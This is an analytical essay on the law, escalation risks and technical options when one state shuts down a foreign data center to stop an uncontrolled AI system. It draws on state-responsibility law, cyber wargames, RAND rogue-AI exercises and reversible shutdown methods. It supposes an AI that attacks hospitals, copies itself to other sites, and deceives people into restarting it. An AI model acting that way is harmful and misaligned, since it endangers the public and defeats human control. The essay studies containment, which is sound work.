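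The simplest way to avoid the injury is to obtain B's consent. Article 20 of the articles on state responsibility, which the United Nations' International Law Commission completed in 2001, provides that a state's valid consent makes an otherwise unlawful act lawful toward that state, as long as the act stays within the limits of the consent. If B agreed that A could disconnect the rented machines, that consent would not cover cutting off the next hall. The consent must also come from someone with authority to speak for B. A data center manager who gave A's engineers the passwords would not have consented on B's behalf. A would not need consent if B ran the shutdown itself.

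### Why countermeasures may be unavailable

Without consent, A would need some other legal ground. One possibility is a countermeasure, an otherwise unlawful act that a state may take in response to another state's unlawful act. Arimatsu and Schmitt (2021) stress in *The Plea of Necessity* that the earlier act must break international law and be attributable to a state. In the invented case, a private firm rented the machines, and there is no sign that B's government directed either the firm or the AI system. If B has done nothing unlawful, A can't take countermeasures against it, even while A's hospitals are under attack.

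A's lawyers might reply that B had neglected a duty of due diligence, which would require it to take feasible steps against cyber operations from its territory that seriously harm other states. Germany accepts such a duty and describes it as an obligation on states not to knowingly allow their territory to be used this way. Israel denies that the duty applies to cyber activities. Even if the duty exists, B doesn't breach it by failing to stop something it lacks the means to stop, and B has no obligation to accept A's help.

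B could also say that it had not knowingly allowed anything, since nobody had told it about the system. A's secrecy may keep the system from learning of the shutdown, but it also deprives A of one of its better legal arguments. A would have a much stronger claim that B was in breach if A had warned B and B had refused to act although it could.

A countermeasure must then be commensurate with the injury A has suffered, and stopping the system may require more than that limit allows. Shutting the system down early, before it had done much damage, could therefore be legally excessive even if that was the best time to act. A would also have to give notice and keep the effects reversible where possible.

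Self-defense fits no better, because it requires an armed attack and lawyers dispute whether it covers attacks that no state is behind. As of 2021, when Arimatsu and Schmitt were writing, no state had relied on it to respond to a hostile cyber operation.

### The plea of necessity, test by test

Necessity, under Article 25 of the same articles, suits A's situation better because it doesn't depend on B having done anything wrong. Arimatsu and Schmitt consider it an overlooked option for responding to cyber operations from private groups or unknown sources. They were writing about operations by people, but the plea depends on the threat rather than who is behind it, so their reasoning should also apply to an AI system that nobody controls.

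A would have to show that it was protecting an essential interest. This should be its easiest task, since the AI system is breaking into hospitals and utilities. The Dutch government has named the electricity grid, the water supply and banking as essential interests, and Germany includes the protection of citizens from serious physical harm. But a government can't establish that an interest is essential just by labeling something critical infrastructure.

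The peril to that interest must also be grave and imminent. The *Tallinn Manual* experts considered a threat grave if it would destroy the interest or leave it largely dysfunctional. An AI system that was only copying patient records might not meet that standard, but one that was shutting down hospitals' equipment probably would. The International Court of Justice has held that even a distant peril can be imminent if it is certain and inevitable. The experts would also let a state act if it had reliable intelligence of a coming operation and might soon lose its last effective chance to prevent it. A could therefore act before the system caused the worst harm, but not merely because the system might become dangerous.

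A may have more trouble showing that the operation was the only way to avert the peril. A must use any lawful alternative that would work, even an expensive or inconvenient one. B's lawyers could ask why A hadn't disconnected its hospitals from the internet or asked B to shut the system down. If B was willing and able to stop the system, A could not plead necessity. Most of the *Tallinn Manual* experts thought the same would apply if a third country offered lawful and effective help. A might answer that B would have been too slow, or that a warning to B could have reached the system. Arimatsu and Schmitt suggest judging such claims by what a reasonable state would have done in the same circumstances.

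When several unlawful methods are about equally likely to succeed, A must also choose the one that does the least harm to other states. The design of the shutdown therefore affects whether the plea succeeds. If A could have stopped the system by cutting off the rented machines, it couldn't defend cutting off all ten halls.

A must not seriously impair an essential interest of B, or of the international community as a whole. Arimatsu and Schmitt explain that once B's essential interests are at risk of serious impairment, the plea is unavailable even if the threat to A is far greater. If it is doubtful whether the impairment is serious, they would decide against the state that relies on the plea. If A shut down all ten halls and B's armed forces lost systems they needed, A would probably fail this test. It could also fail if it spared the government's hall but unknowingly shut down one that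 ran emergency dispatch for a large city.

Finally, A cannot plead necessity if it contributed to the emergency, or if the obligation it broke rules out that plea. The invented case doesn't specify where the AI system came from. If a laboratory run by A's government had built the system and let it escape, B would have a strong argument that A contributed to the emergency.

Experts also disagree about whether necessity can ever justify the use of force. Some of the *Tallinn Manual* group thought it could in limited circumstances, while others thought a state needed a claim of self-defense or authorization from the UN Security Council. An operation that permanently stops a system from working may count as force even if it breaks nothing physically. A would therefore have a better chance of pleading necessity for a temporary disconnection than for one that ruined the machines.

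Even a successful plea of necessity might not remove B's grievance. Legal experts disagree about whether necessity stops an act from being wrongful or only excuses the state that committed it. If necessity is only an excuse, A did wrong but escapes responsibility, and B could accept A's plea and still regard itself as the injured party. The articles also leave open whether A would have to compensate B for material losses.

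### How design may still affect the response

The skeptics' argument is strongest on whether B will feel wronged, but B must also decide how to respond. It could protest, expel diplomats, impose sanctions, retaliate against A's networks or use military force. B might respond more mildly to a limited shutdown even if it never believed A's explanation.

The law gives B some reason to do so. If A has acted unlawfully, B may take countermeasures of its own, but these too must be commensurate with the injury. A short outage on the rented machines would justify less than a long outage across ten halls. B could use force in self-defense only against an armed attack, a term the International Court of Justice reserves for the gravest uses of force. Physical destruction or injury would make a claim of self-defense much easier to support. States could still disagree about what counts as an armed attack,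 because the United States holds that any use of force does, and France accepts that a cyber operation could qualify without physical damage.

Past behavior also suggests that governments rarely escalate over cyber operations. Borghard and Lonergan cite a survey by Brandon Valeriano and colleagues of incidents between rival states from 2000 to 2014. Most of the responses that did escalate remained low in severity, usually within one step of the original incident. Borghard and Lonergan attribute this partly to the limited and often temporary effects of cyber operations and the time victims need to identify the attacker. They found only two cases in which a state had answered a cyber operation with military force, both against non-state groups (the United States against Islamic State in 2015 and Israel against Hamas in 2019). The same two researchers later wrote about using cyber operations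 to wind down a crisis in Lonergan and Lonergan (2022), *Cyber Operations, Accommodative Signaling, and the De-Escalation of International Crises*.

This record offers State A some reassurance, but none of those incidents was an open shutdown of a foreign data center. Borghard and Lonergan also concede that governments may perceive harm differently, so an operation that seems mild to one may cross a critical threshold for another. They think the danger is greatest when the stakes are high and a state that wants to escalate has no suitable cyber operation ready, because it may then turn to conventional weapons. State B could be in that position if it feared the outage was the start of a war.

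B may also have declared certain targets off limits in advance. War on the Rocks' *Cyber Signaling and Nuclear Deterrence* reports that Russia, during the Ukraine crisis, warned that a cyberattack on its satellites would justify war, while denying that one had taken place. The denial may have left Russia free not to carry out the threat. If A announced its shutdown to explain itself, B could not avoid the issue by denying the intrusion and would have to respond in public. A limited design might then matter most as a reason B's leaders could give for not retaliating harder.

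## How people respond to limited attacks in wargames and survey experiments

If a limited design gives State B's leaders a reason to hold back, people who face a limited attack should want less retaliation than people who face a careless one. Researchers can test this with a survey experiment, which compares the answers of people given different versions of the same story, or with a wargame, in which players act as officials and decide together what to do. Most existing studies vary the weapon or the damage but not the attacker's restraint. That limits their value for State A, because an attacker can be careful or reckless with either a cyberattack or a missile strike.

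### The means of attack and the damage it does

Kreps and Schneider (2019) asked whether Americans care how an attack happens when its effects are the same. Schneider (2018) describes the design in *Cyber and Cross-Domain Deterrence*. The experiment used nine versions of an attack on an American power plant, each combining a means (cyber, conventional or nuclear) with a result (economic damage, loss of life or nuclear fallout). According to a summary on the political science site Good Authority, 42% of respondents supported airstrikes in response to a cyberattack that killed thousands of Americans, compared with 55% for a conventional attack and 62% for a nuclear attack that did the same harm.

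Nobody has fully explained the 13-point gap between cyber and conventional attacks. Hedgecock and Sukin (2023) point out in *Responding to Uncertainty* that people respond psychologically to cyber and conventional terrorism in similar ways, so the gap probably doesn't exist just because hacking frightens them less.

For State A, the result favors shutting down the machines through a network rather than with a missile, even if B infers the same motives either way. It doesn't show that B would give A credit for choosing the machines carefully, because the attacker showed no restraint in any of the nine versions. The 42% figure also comes from a mass-casualty attack. Fewer people would presumably want airstrikes over a data center outage that killed nobody, so restraint would have less anger to reduce.

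The World's *Ladder theory part II* (2022) describes an experiment by Leal and Musgrave that is closer to A's choices because it covered the attacker's reasons and targets as well as the damage. People wanted harsher retaliation as the harm grew, though the increase was not linear. They wanted the same retaliation for billions of dollars of economic damage as for several deaths. The reason for the attack and the kind of organization it hit mattered less than the attack itself.

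This is evidence against any expectation that State A's explanation would calm B's public. It is weaker evidence against the limits themselves, because an attacker in a short story gives up nothing by stating a reason. Learning that an attacker hit a company rather than a ministry is also different from learning that it left the ministry's machines in the same building running when it could have disabled them.

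Damage affects responses so much that a mild response to a careful shutdown might mean only that B's public lost less, not that B saw the care as a sign of good intent. To show that B saw it that way, an experiment has to keep the damage the same and change only what the attacker chose to do.

### Who the attacker is and who is judging

B will also judge the shutdown partly by who carried it out. *Cyberattacks and public opinion* reports a discrete-choice experiment, in which 2,025 Americans chose between options that differed in several features. Respondents were less willing to support retaliation when they were less certain who was responsible, but this doubt helped suspected allies more than suspected rivals. Respondents fell back on their existing, politically influenced views of the suspected country.

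If A announces that it carried out the shutdown, it removes the doubt that was holding B's public back, so openness helps only if A's explanation restrains the public more than the doubt did. A rival of B may have less to lose by admitting responsibility, because B's public would give it less benefit of the doubt anyway. B might also know that A was responsible but not why. People could well rely on the same prior views to judge A's motive, but the experiment concerned doubt about who had attacked and didn't test this.

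*The Price of Peace* (Kertzer, Rathbun and Rathbun, 2019) tested how people interpret a costly signal of peaceful intent, using two survey experiments on the American public about the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran. The people most likely to change their minds were those who needed reassurance least, so the signals pushed opinions further apart. This result contradicts the usual assumption in theories of signaling that a signal's cost makes its meaning obvious.

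This could happen inside B's cabinet. Suppose the foreign minister thinks hostile intent is 30% likely, the defense minister thinks it is 80% likely, and both learn that A spared the military's hall. If both use the earlier estimates that a safety-minded state would spare the hall 90% of the time and a hostile one 30% of the time, their estimates of hostile intent fall to 12.5% and about 57%. The gap narrows from 50 points to about 45.

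Now suppose the defense minister thinks a hostile state would spare the hall 80% of the time, because a competent deception would require it. The foreign minister's estimate still falls to 12.5%, but the defense minister's falls only to about 78%. Their estimates are now about 66 points apart, although both ministers saw the same act and neither made an arithmetic error.

The Iran experiments therefore support the skeptics' point that suspicious people can discount the evidence meant to reassure them. They also suggest that A should care less about average opinion in B than about the views of the people who control B's response. If the defense minister can order retaliation alone, persuading the foreign minister may not help.

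A's task could be harder than Iran's because Iran made its concessions after long negotiations, whereas A's restraint would come with an intrusion that B had not agreed to. It could also be easier, because B's ministers would have technicians who could examine the data center, while members of the public had to judge Iran from a distance.

### What players did in cyber wargames

Players in wargames have often responded cautiously to cyber operations. In games described in The Monkey Cage's *Frankly, the United States is under attack* (2018), players representing Beijing's leaders tended to wait, gather intelligence and lobby other governments, and seemed to prefer this to launching offensive cyber operations. In a related survey experiment with 800 people recruited through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for paid online tasks, about 52% chose to de-escalate, 30% chose minor diplomatic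 or economic escalation, and 18% chose an escalatory cyber operation.

Jensen and Valeriano argue more broadly that cyber operations have a calming effect in the Atlantic Council's *What do we know about cyber escalation* (2019). One of their examples is from June 2019, when Iran shot down an American drone and the United States replied with a limited cyber operation instead of airstrikes. The Institute for Defense Analyses, a nonprofit that advises the US government, summarizes their argument as being that such operations have given great powers "escalatory offramps". According to the institute, Jensen and Valeriano base this claim on their own study of rival states and on other researchers' simulations and surveys.

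In the Iranian example, however, the cyber operation was a mild reply to a physical attack, whereas in an emergency shutdown it would be the provocation. The example gives State A some reason to hope that State B would respond with a limited cyber operation, but it doesn't show that B would regard the shutdown as harmless. Even a limited reply could be dangerous if it hit A's networks while A was still defending its hospitals against the AI system.

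The Atlantic Council's *What do we know about cyber operations during militarized crises?* argues that the research does not justify confidence in cyber operations as a way to calm a crisis. It discusses reversible operations as part of deductive research, which reasons from assumptions about how states behave rather than observing how people respond.

Schneider's review of the evidence found that wargames and surveys of Americans had shown no signs of escalation in response to cyber operations, but that wargames had produced no evidence that such operations work as signals. Schneider attributes the lack of evidence for signaling partly to the difficulty of connecting an action to its effect and partly to the problem of cheap talk. Players may therefore hold back without understanding what the attacker meant. If B did the same, A might mistake its restraint for proof that the design had worked,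 and rely on that design again in a more dangerous crisis.

*Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023) describes a much larger game, with 580 players in 115 teams. About 71% of the players were Americans, and many had military, government or industry experience. Each team acted as the cabinet of a nuclear-armed state in a dispute with an equally strong neighbor. In the first scenario, the neighbor seized a contested region. In the second, it invaded and mobilized its nuclear forces.

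The researchers varied whether each side could use a cyberattack to stop the other from launching nuclear weapons. Some teams had a way into the neighbor's command system, some learned that the neighbor had a way into theirs, some had both problems to consider, and a control group had neither. No team used nuclear weapons in the first scenario. The results for the second were as follows:

| What the team knew | Teams that used nuclear weapons |
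|---|---|
| It could disable the neighbor's system, and its own was safe | 21% |
| Each side could disable the other's system | 11% |
| Only the neighbor could disable the other side's system | 0% |
| Neither side could disable the other's system | 0% |

Fear of being hacked did not drive the teams to strike first. Among players whose team was vulnerable and had no cyber weapon of its own, 60% in the first scenario and 48% in the second said the vulnerability had made them more restrained about nuclear weapons. But some vulnerable teams protected themselves by letting lower-ranking commanders launch nuclear weapons, or by automating the launch. One team told its commanders to retaliate with nuclear weapons if anyone successfully attacked its command system, even without a nuclear attack.

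After a shutdown, B would know that A could reach machines in a building that serves B's armed forces. The game suggests that B might respond calmly at first but then change its military procedures in ways that make a later crisis harder to control. It also shows that a mistake could end very badly if the military's hall had any role in nuclear command and B had already given orders like that team's.

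Of the teams that had the cyber weapon and no vulnerability, 45% used it in the first scenario and 82% in the second. A government that had built a tool for disabling foreign data centers might also use it too soon, although stopping one AI system would offer much less of a military advantage than blocking a nuclear launch.

The game could not test whether restraint reassures a victim. Teams had no live opponent, so they never saw a rival spare a target or keep a promise to stop. They also learned about a weakness without suffering an attack on it. The designers deliberately made the cyber weapon more effective than a real one would probably be. This suits a search for worst cases, but B can learn little from it about an ordinary outage.

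### What players proposed in AI emergencies

RAND's exercises on rogue AI agents are closer to an emergency shutdown, though their players represented only one government. The four runs in 2025 had 50 participants in total, 17 of them current or former US officials and most of the others researchers. Smith and colleagues collected the players' proposals and arguments but did not randomly vary the scenario, so the exercises can't show what caused any particular choice.

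The players wanted a private channel to Beijing in place before any crisis so that their emergency cooperation with China would work. They also wanted ways to deter states that might exploit the confusion. A player in B's position might see an uninvited shutdown as either an attempt to help or an opportunistic attack.

Players had fewer clear ideas about foreign computers. They recognized that many robots in the United States come from abroad and that shutting them down would require working with foreign companies. In every run, they also looked for ways to attack the rogue AI itself. Their suggestions ranged from isolating one infected data center to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which can disable electronics over a wide area. They did not decide what to do if the infected data center was in a country that refused to help.

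The RAND players said that uncertainty about further attacks would push them toward more aggressive responses, including disruptive preventive ones. This matters for an end date because, if B's officials felt the same, a believable commitment that A had finished might restrain them more than a detailed account of what A had already done. The players' worry shows that a victim would value reassurance about the future, but because no attacker offered them such a commitment, the game didn't test whether an intruder could provide it.

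The players also asked for more precise ways to switch off dangerous systems without switching off everything, because they feared the effects on their own population. They saw the practical value of a limited shutdown when planning one at home, but this doesn't show whether they would have seen a foreign government's precision as friendly.

*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes three exercises, run in Germany, the Netherlands and France, in which 15 to 20 senior officials played members of a cabinet. In the scenario, criminals were using FlowGPT, a fictional AI model backed by the officials' own government, to carry out cyberattacks. In the second turn, an equally capable rival model appeared that had few safeguards and that anyone could download.

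Participants found it hard to act against FlowGPT's developer because doing so meant admitting that the government had backed a dangerous product. They also depended on the developer for information about the model's risks. If A's account concerned one of B's national champions, B's ministers would have a political reason to reject it and might have no independent way to check it. They could then dismiss even a carefully limited shutdown as an attack on a successful company.

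The officials spent time debating whether they faced a national crisis, and found international negotiations too slow for the emergency. They disagreed about whether to share intelligence only with trusted partners or more widely, including with possible adversaries. These difficulties strengthen the case for agreeing on thresholds and contacts beforehand. The exercise does not show how officials would react to an intrusion, because the model remained under its developer's control in the first turn and no foreign government shut anything down.

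Players were more willing to attack foreign AI projects in Intelligence Rising, a game about states and companies racing to develop advanced AI. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on 43 games played over nearly four years. It reports that races often split players into national blocs, and that the losing bloc then used military action to stop the winner from deploying its AI. Cyber espionage was widespread, and deception was common even after players agreed to slow down.

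These findings come from three facilitators' recollections, and the game was about a race, so B can't use them to estimate how often real states would behave this way. But they show that hostile sabotage of an AI project comes readily to mind for people who think about the subject. A player who had just seen a losing bloc attack the winner's computers could easily interpret A's shutdown as the same kind of attack, especially if B was ahead of A in AI.

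### The missing experiment

In a direct test, every respondent could read that State A entered a data center in State B without permission, disabled it, and said it was stopping an uncontrolled AI system. Researchers would randomly vary four features of A's conduct and keep the damage the same, so that any difference in the answers came from those features.

| Feature | Limited version | Comparison version | What stays the same |
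|---|---|---|---|
| Reversibility | A disconnects the machines and gives B what it needs to restore them | A wrecks the machines, and B replaces them from stock | Service returns after three days at the same total cost |
| Exemption | A's tool contains an instruction to skip the military's hall | A's tool tries to disable the military's hall and fails | The military's hall keeps running |
| Host observers | A lets B's engineers check its records | A refuses to let them do so | B's engineers can examine the machines on site |
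| End date | A publishes a date for leaving B's networks | A gives no date | A still has access when respondents answer |

Two versions of each feature would make 16 stories. Researchers should ask respondents how likely A is to be hostile, and then which response they prefer, from a protest to military force. If people preferred a milder response to the limited versions but thought A just as likely to be hostile, restraint would have helped without showing intent. If they also thought A less likely to be hostile, that would support the view that design can show a limited aim.

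The experiment would need about 3,100 people to test all four features separately. This assumes that about half the respondents want to retaliate and that researchers want an 80% chance of detecting a 5-percentage-point effect at the usual 5% significance level. Each feature divides the whole sample in half, and each half needs about (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2 × 0.25 ÷ 0.05², or 1,568 people. Testing whether two features reinforce each other by the same 5 points would take a total sample about four times as large.

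Researchers should also vary whether A is B's ally or rival and, before respondents read the story, measure how suspicious they are of other countries. Otherwise the average could hide the polarization that Kertzer and colleagues found. Some respondents should be officials, and many should live outside the United States, since nearly all the survey evidence so far comes from Americans.

Even a large survey would give respondents facts that B's technicians would have to discover, such as whether A's tool skipped the military's hall on purpose. A wargame could instead give teams incomplete logs and conflicting reports. It could also have teams play State A, with secret orders for some to stop the AI system and for others to cripple B. Counting which limits each group accepted would give a first estimate of how often a saboteur would copy those limits, and so of how much they should reassure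 B.

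## Reversible disconnection or destruction

If State A destroys the rented machines, State B can see little difference between the operation and sabotage. If A disconnects them reversibly, it forgoes the lasting damage that a state trying to weaken B would presumably want. How much this should reassure B depends on how completely B can undo the disconnection and whether it needs A's help to do so.

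### Six ways to stop a data center

The table ranks six methods from easiest to hardest to undo. Cutting power in order means letting programs save their work and close before the electricity goes off. Locking data with a key held in trust means A encrypts the data and a neutral party keeps the key. The times are rough estimates and assume that B's technicians already know what A did.

| Means | What users of the site lose | Time to restore service | What B can verify |
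|---|---|---|---|
| Suspending accounts | The suspended customers' use of the machines | Minutes to hours | Which accounts are suspended, if the operator's records are reliable |
| Isolating the network | Every service that needs an outside connection | Minutes to hours | That the connection is down and the machines are still there |
| Cutting power in order | Use of the machines, and any work that programs failed to save | Hours to a few days | That the equipment looks undamaged; the state of the data only after a restart |
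| Locking data with a key held in trust | Use of the data until the trustee releases the key | Hours to days after the release | That the data is still there and, by unlocking a sample, that the key works |
| Erasing data | Everything without a backup copy | Days to weeks, or never | That the data is gone, but not always what it was |
| Damaging equipment | The machines, and any data stored only on them | Weeks to months | The damage, but perhaps little about the AI system |

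Once B's technicians find out what A changed, they can reconnect a cable, restart a machine or reopen an account without A's permission. But they can't unlock well-encrypted data without the key, so locking data this way leaves B dependent on other people's promises, even though no data is lost.

It can also do great harm in the meantime. *Countermeasures in international law and their role in cyberspace* (Dias, 2024), a paper for the British think tank Chatham House, describes the ransomware attacks that hit Costa Rica between April and June 2022. Tax and customs systems stopped working, exporters lost millions of dollars, teachers went unpaid, and doctors couldn't open patients' records, which delayed treatment. The government refused to pay the $25 million ransom, declared a national emergency and sought help from three other governments and Microsoft.

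The attackers in Costa Rica were criminals who kept the key and wanted money, whereas A would give the key to a trustee and ask for no payment. But a clinic that can't open its records is in the same position whoever has the key. B's technicians would find encrypted files before they heard about any trustee, and would probably assume the operation was ransomware.

The methods that are easiest to reverse are not always the most effective at stopping an AI system. A system with stolen credentials may keep operating after A suspends the firm's accounts. If A isolates the network, the system can keep running inside the building and damage any data it can reach. Cutting the power stops it but also clears the machines' working memory, which may hold the best evidence of what the system was doing. A would need that evidence to convince B that the emergency was real.

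### Rowe's conditions for a reversible attack

In *Towards Reversible Cyberattacks*, Rowe (2010) of the US Naval Postgraduate School considers how a military could disable an enemy's computers and later restore them. Rowe points out that an attacker can repair damaged data and programs by overwriting them with the correct versions, which is impossible with damaged hardware. Ideally, in Rowe's view, the attacker could easily repair the damage but the victim couldn't.

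That ideal suits a war, in which the attacker wants the enemy's computers to stay off until the fighting ends. State A has a similar concern, since the AI system or the firm might persuade B's technicians to reconnect the system. But if only A can restore the site, B has to trust A's good faith, and the reversible design was meant to reduce the need for that trust.

One of Rowe's conditions for reversing an attack is that the attacker choose its targets precisely, partly so that it knows what to restore. Precision also lets the attacker measure the effect and undo part of the attack if it goes too far. In the invented case, if A had disconnected a neighboring customer's machines by mistake, it could restore them within the hour, provided it had kept track of which machines it touched.

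The victim should also know who attacked, because the attacker knows best how to reverse the damage. Rowe suggests that attackers mark their code with cryptographic signatures that nobody else could forge. B could then confirm that the code came from A and wouldn't waste days suspecting other countries. Rowe argues that signatures would also let attackers prove that none of their code remained on the victim's system, but a signature identifies only the code that carries it, so B would still have to search for code that A had left unsigned.

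An attack can also become harder to reverse over time. A victim may close its internet connections, which shuts out the attacker who was going to make the repairs. It may also load the wrong backups and end up with incompatible software. B's technicians would close connections and load backups in any serious intrusion, so A would need to give B restoration instructions very early, perhaps before B believed anything else A said.

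Finally, the attacker must be able to stop quickly. Rowe cites the cyberattacks on Georgia that accompanied Russia's invasion in August 2008. The attackers had coordinated mainly during planning, so Rowe thinks the attacks would have continued for quite a while even if Georgia had surrendered midway. If A's tool ran on a fixed plan at a dozen sites, B could keep losing machines even after shutting down the AI system itself.

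Rowe expects reversible attacks to encourage some restraint in response. If A's operation is reversible, B may choose a reversible response, because a more destructive one would look like escalation. Rowe also thinks attackers would have good reason to limit damage if they had to pay for repairs. A could offer to pay B's restoration costs, which would be a larger commitment for a state planning extensive damage than for one planning a short outage.

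Rowe argues from technique and law but does not test whether victims respond with the hoped-for restraint. Rowe was also writing about states already in conflict, where the victim has no doubt that the attacker is hostile. The paper's technical conditions apply to an emergency shutdown better than its expectations about restraint do, because computers fail and recover in the same way whatever the intruder's motive.

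### What can outlast the outage

Even an attack that damages no data can have permanent effects. Once the attacks on Georgia stopped, repairing the websites was fairly straightforward, but the government had been unable to tell its citizens what to do during an invasion. Rowe also gives the example of a hospital patient who dies because a computer controlling a respirator responds too late. An outage can leave people distrustful of their computers long after the machines work again.

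"Reversible" is therefore a matter of degree, and it helps to say what has recovered and what hasn't. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, divide recovery into four layers. They devised the layers for AI incidents, as part of a test of whether an incident has done irreversible harm across borders, and not for shutdowns. Adapted to State A's operation, the layers might mean the following:

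- **Containment:** A's tool has stopped, and no more machines are going offline.
- **Control restoration:** B and the data center's operator again decide who can use the site, and A has no access left.
- **Technical state restoration:** the machines, programs and data work as they did before.
- **Societal state restoration:** hospitals have cleared their backlogs, customers have returned, and people trust the site about as much as they used to.

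Gomez and colleagues treat the layers as a sequence, but a shutdown could complete them out of order. Every machine might be running normally within a day while A still had access to the building's control systems. An ordinary customer would consider that a full recovery, but B's defense ministry wouldn't, because A could cause another outage whenever it liked.

Remote repair makes this problem worse. It can shorten the outage, but A must keep its access until the repair is finished, which prolongs the intrusion. A can avoid this by choosing a method that B can undo alone and then giving up its access. This is a reason to isolate the network or cut power rather than lock data, even when a trustee has the key.

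Restoring the technical state can also take longer than restarting the machines. Suppose a hospital keeps prescriptions in one data hall and laboratory results in another. If the prescriptions are restored as of midnight and the results as of noon, the two sets of records will disagree about half a day of treatment. Staff may then have to correct them by hand, and the data center's logs would not record when they finished.

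Lost computation is easier to estimate. Suppose a customer in a neighboring hall runs a long calculation on 1,000 machines and saves its progress every four hours. A sudden power cut would destroy two hours of work per machine on average, or 2,000 machine-hours. An orderly shutdown would save nearly all of it. But if the machines stay off for three days, the customer also loses 72,000 machine-hours of use. The orderly shutdown would prevent less than 3% of the total loss, so A would help that customer much more by keeping the outage short.

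The same outage may also matter more to one host than to another. *Countermeasures in Cyberspace* (Chen, Coco and colleagues, 2024) reports discussions between European and Chinese legal experts. The Chinese team observed that an attack that disconnects the internet has very different implications for countries with more and less developed networks. It argued that the pressure on a state comes from the harm the state perceives rather than the actual harm. It also argued that China would treat a violation of its cyber sovereignty very differently from Britain, which doesn't recognize such a rule. On this view, even if A restored every machine in a Chinese data center within an hour, Beijing could still consider the shutdown a serious injury.

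### What Article 49 requires

International law gives A a reason to prefer disconnection, at least if A can present the shutdown as a countermeasure. That is doubtful when B has done nothing unlawful. Article 49 of the articles on state responsibility limits a countermeasure to temporarily suspending a duty that A owes to B. It also requires A to act, as far as possible, in a way that lets it resume that duty later.

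The text concerns A's duty rather than B's machines, so a very narrow reading might let A wreck a data center as long as it resumed respecting B's territory afterward. Dias reads the text more broadly, as also covering the measure's effects. If several measures would work and one has reversible effects, A must choose that one. A doesn't have to find the most reversible measure available, and permanent harm, such as lost revenue or damage to a company's reputation, doesn't automatically put it in breach. A could therefore choose between isolating the network and cutting the power if both would work, but it would struggle to justify erasing the data.

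The European and Chinese teams disagreed about whether international law currently permits cyber countermeasures, but they agreed that any countermeasure must be temporary and, as far as possible, reversible. A host trained in either tradition would therefore probably recognize the rule A was following.

Following the rule is weaker evidence of A's intent. Countermeasures are meant to pressure another state into meeting its obligations, and Dias notes that hard-to-reverse measures can be more coercive and could easily amount to punishment. But a reversible countermeasure is still coercive. If A calls its shutdown a countermeasure, it tells B that the outage is meant to change B's behavior, whereas the case for an emergency shutdown is that A wants to stop the AI system and needs nothing else from B.

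A hostile state also has reasons to disconnect B's computers instead of destroying them. It may want a respectable legal argument, or it may need the computers offline for only a few hours while it does something else. Suppose, for illustration, that a safety-minded state would choose disconnection over destruction 95% of the time and a hostile one 60% of the time. Suppose also that B initially thinks there is a 60% chance that A is hostile. If A disconnects the computers, B's estimate falls only to about 49%. If A destroys them, it rises to about 92%.

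With these numbers, disconnection does more to avoid suspicion than to remove it. This difference could grow if reversible methods became standard practice. According to the security news site OODA Loop, US Navy and Air Force researchers have predicted that reversible cyber weapons might become so common that people would consider using irreversible ones a war crime. Hostile states would then use reversible methods too, and B would learn almost nothing from A's decision to disconnect.

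### The far end of the scale

*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, RAND, 2025) examines measures the United States might take alone and at short notice against an AI system that had spread around the world and threatened catastrophe. Two of them, electromagnetic pulse and a global internet shutdown, show what A would avoid by disconnecting one data center.

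An electromagnetic pulse attack would detonate nuclear warheads in space to damage electronics on the ground. Vermeer estimates that covering an area the size of the contiguous United States with a strong pulse would take roughly 50 to 100 detonations. A windowless building with metal siding would weaken the pulse about tenfold, and large computing facilities may be especially well shielded. The attack might therefore black out a country's power grid without directly damaging the machines it was aimed at.

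Some devices might need only a reset, but the pulse could permanently damage others. The host might not wait to find out why they had failed. Vermeer warns that the attack would look exactly like a preemptive nuclear strike unless governments communicated and credibly signaled their intent. A country with nuclear weapons might use them to retaliate.

A global internet shutdown would be easier to undo, since some versions would leave the equipment intact. It would still interrupt finance, public safety, industrial control systems and military functions in countries uninvolved in the emergency. A capable AI system might also keep communicating through the internet's many alternative routes. Even a successful shutdown would only contain the system, and people would have to coordinate its eradication without the internet.

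A reversible operation isn't necessarily limited. A network outage across a continent may be easier to repair than a single burned server, but much harder to present as a narrow safety measure. Vermeer deliberately leaves out local measures such as cutting power to data centers, but judges that when authorities can identify specific targets, these measures would probably be better than a pulse, with less collateral damage and less risk of massive retaliation. This somewhat supports A's choice of means, but doesn't establish that B would accept it.

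### The system that survives

Disconnection leaves the AI system's weights and programs on its storage devices, so someone could restart it by mistake, for profit or because the system had deceived them. A could destroy the devices to be certain that these copies would never run again, and it might argue that sparing them would put B's feelings ahead of A's own hospitals.

The strength of this argument depends on how likely the system is to be running elsewhere and how likely someone is to restart it. Suppose A thinks there is a 30% chance that the system has already copied itself to another site, and a 5% chance that someone will restart the disconnected copy. The system then has a 33.5% chance of surviving if A disconnects the machines, and a 30% chance if A destroys them. Destruction lowers the chance of survival by only 3.5 percentage points, and may also destroy the records that show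 where any other copies went. If the chance of a restart is 40%, however, disconnection leaves the system a 58% chance of surviving, and destruction looks much more reasonable.

A therefore has to make a restart unlikely, most directly by controlling who has the storage. If A takes the storage out of the country, B may conclude that A came to steal a valuable model along with other customers' data. If B keeps it, A must trust a government that may doubt the system was ever dangerous. A compromise would be to leave the storage in B, sealed and encrypted, with A and B each holding half of the key so that neither could open it alone.

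Rowe suggests that a neutral third party, such as the United Nations, could hold the key. It could also verify the attacker's signatures and assess the damage, and both sides might find its conclusions easier to accept. The two governments would have to agree on the third party, which they would be very unlikely to manage in the first hours of a crisis. The third party would also become a target for the AI system and anyone else who wanted the key.

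Staged restoration would reduce the cost of keeping the system offline. Customers whose machines had shown no sign of the system could return first, followed by the firm's other work, while the storage holding the system stayed disconnected. After each stage, technicians would check for signs of the system before continuing. Rowe proposes staged repair for a different purpose, to let two enemies recover in alternating steps so that neither gains a significant advantage. In a shutdown, the stages would protect against a hidden copy, and each would give B a visible sign that A was keeping its promise.

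A's schedule would need to allow for repeat disconnections. If technicians found the system in a hall they had just restored, they would have to disconnect the hall again, and B might see this as a broken promise. An automatic expiry would be worse in that case, because it would restore service whether or not anyone had checked the hall.

Joint checks could settle when each stage was safe. Technicians from both countries could examine a sealed copy of the storage on an isolated machine and compare their findings with A's account. B would see the evidence for itself, and A would learn whether it had missed anything. The main difficulty is that either country might recognize commercial secrets or intelligence methods in the material. Negotiating what the technicians could examine would probably take longer than the shutdown itself.

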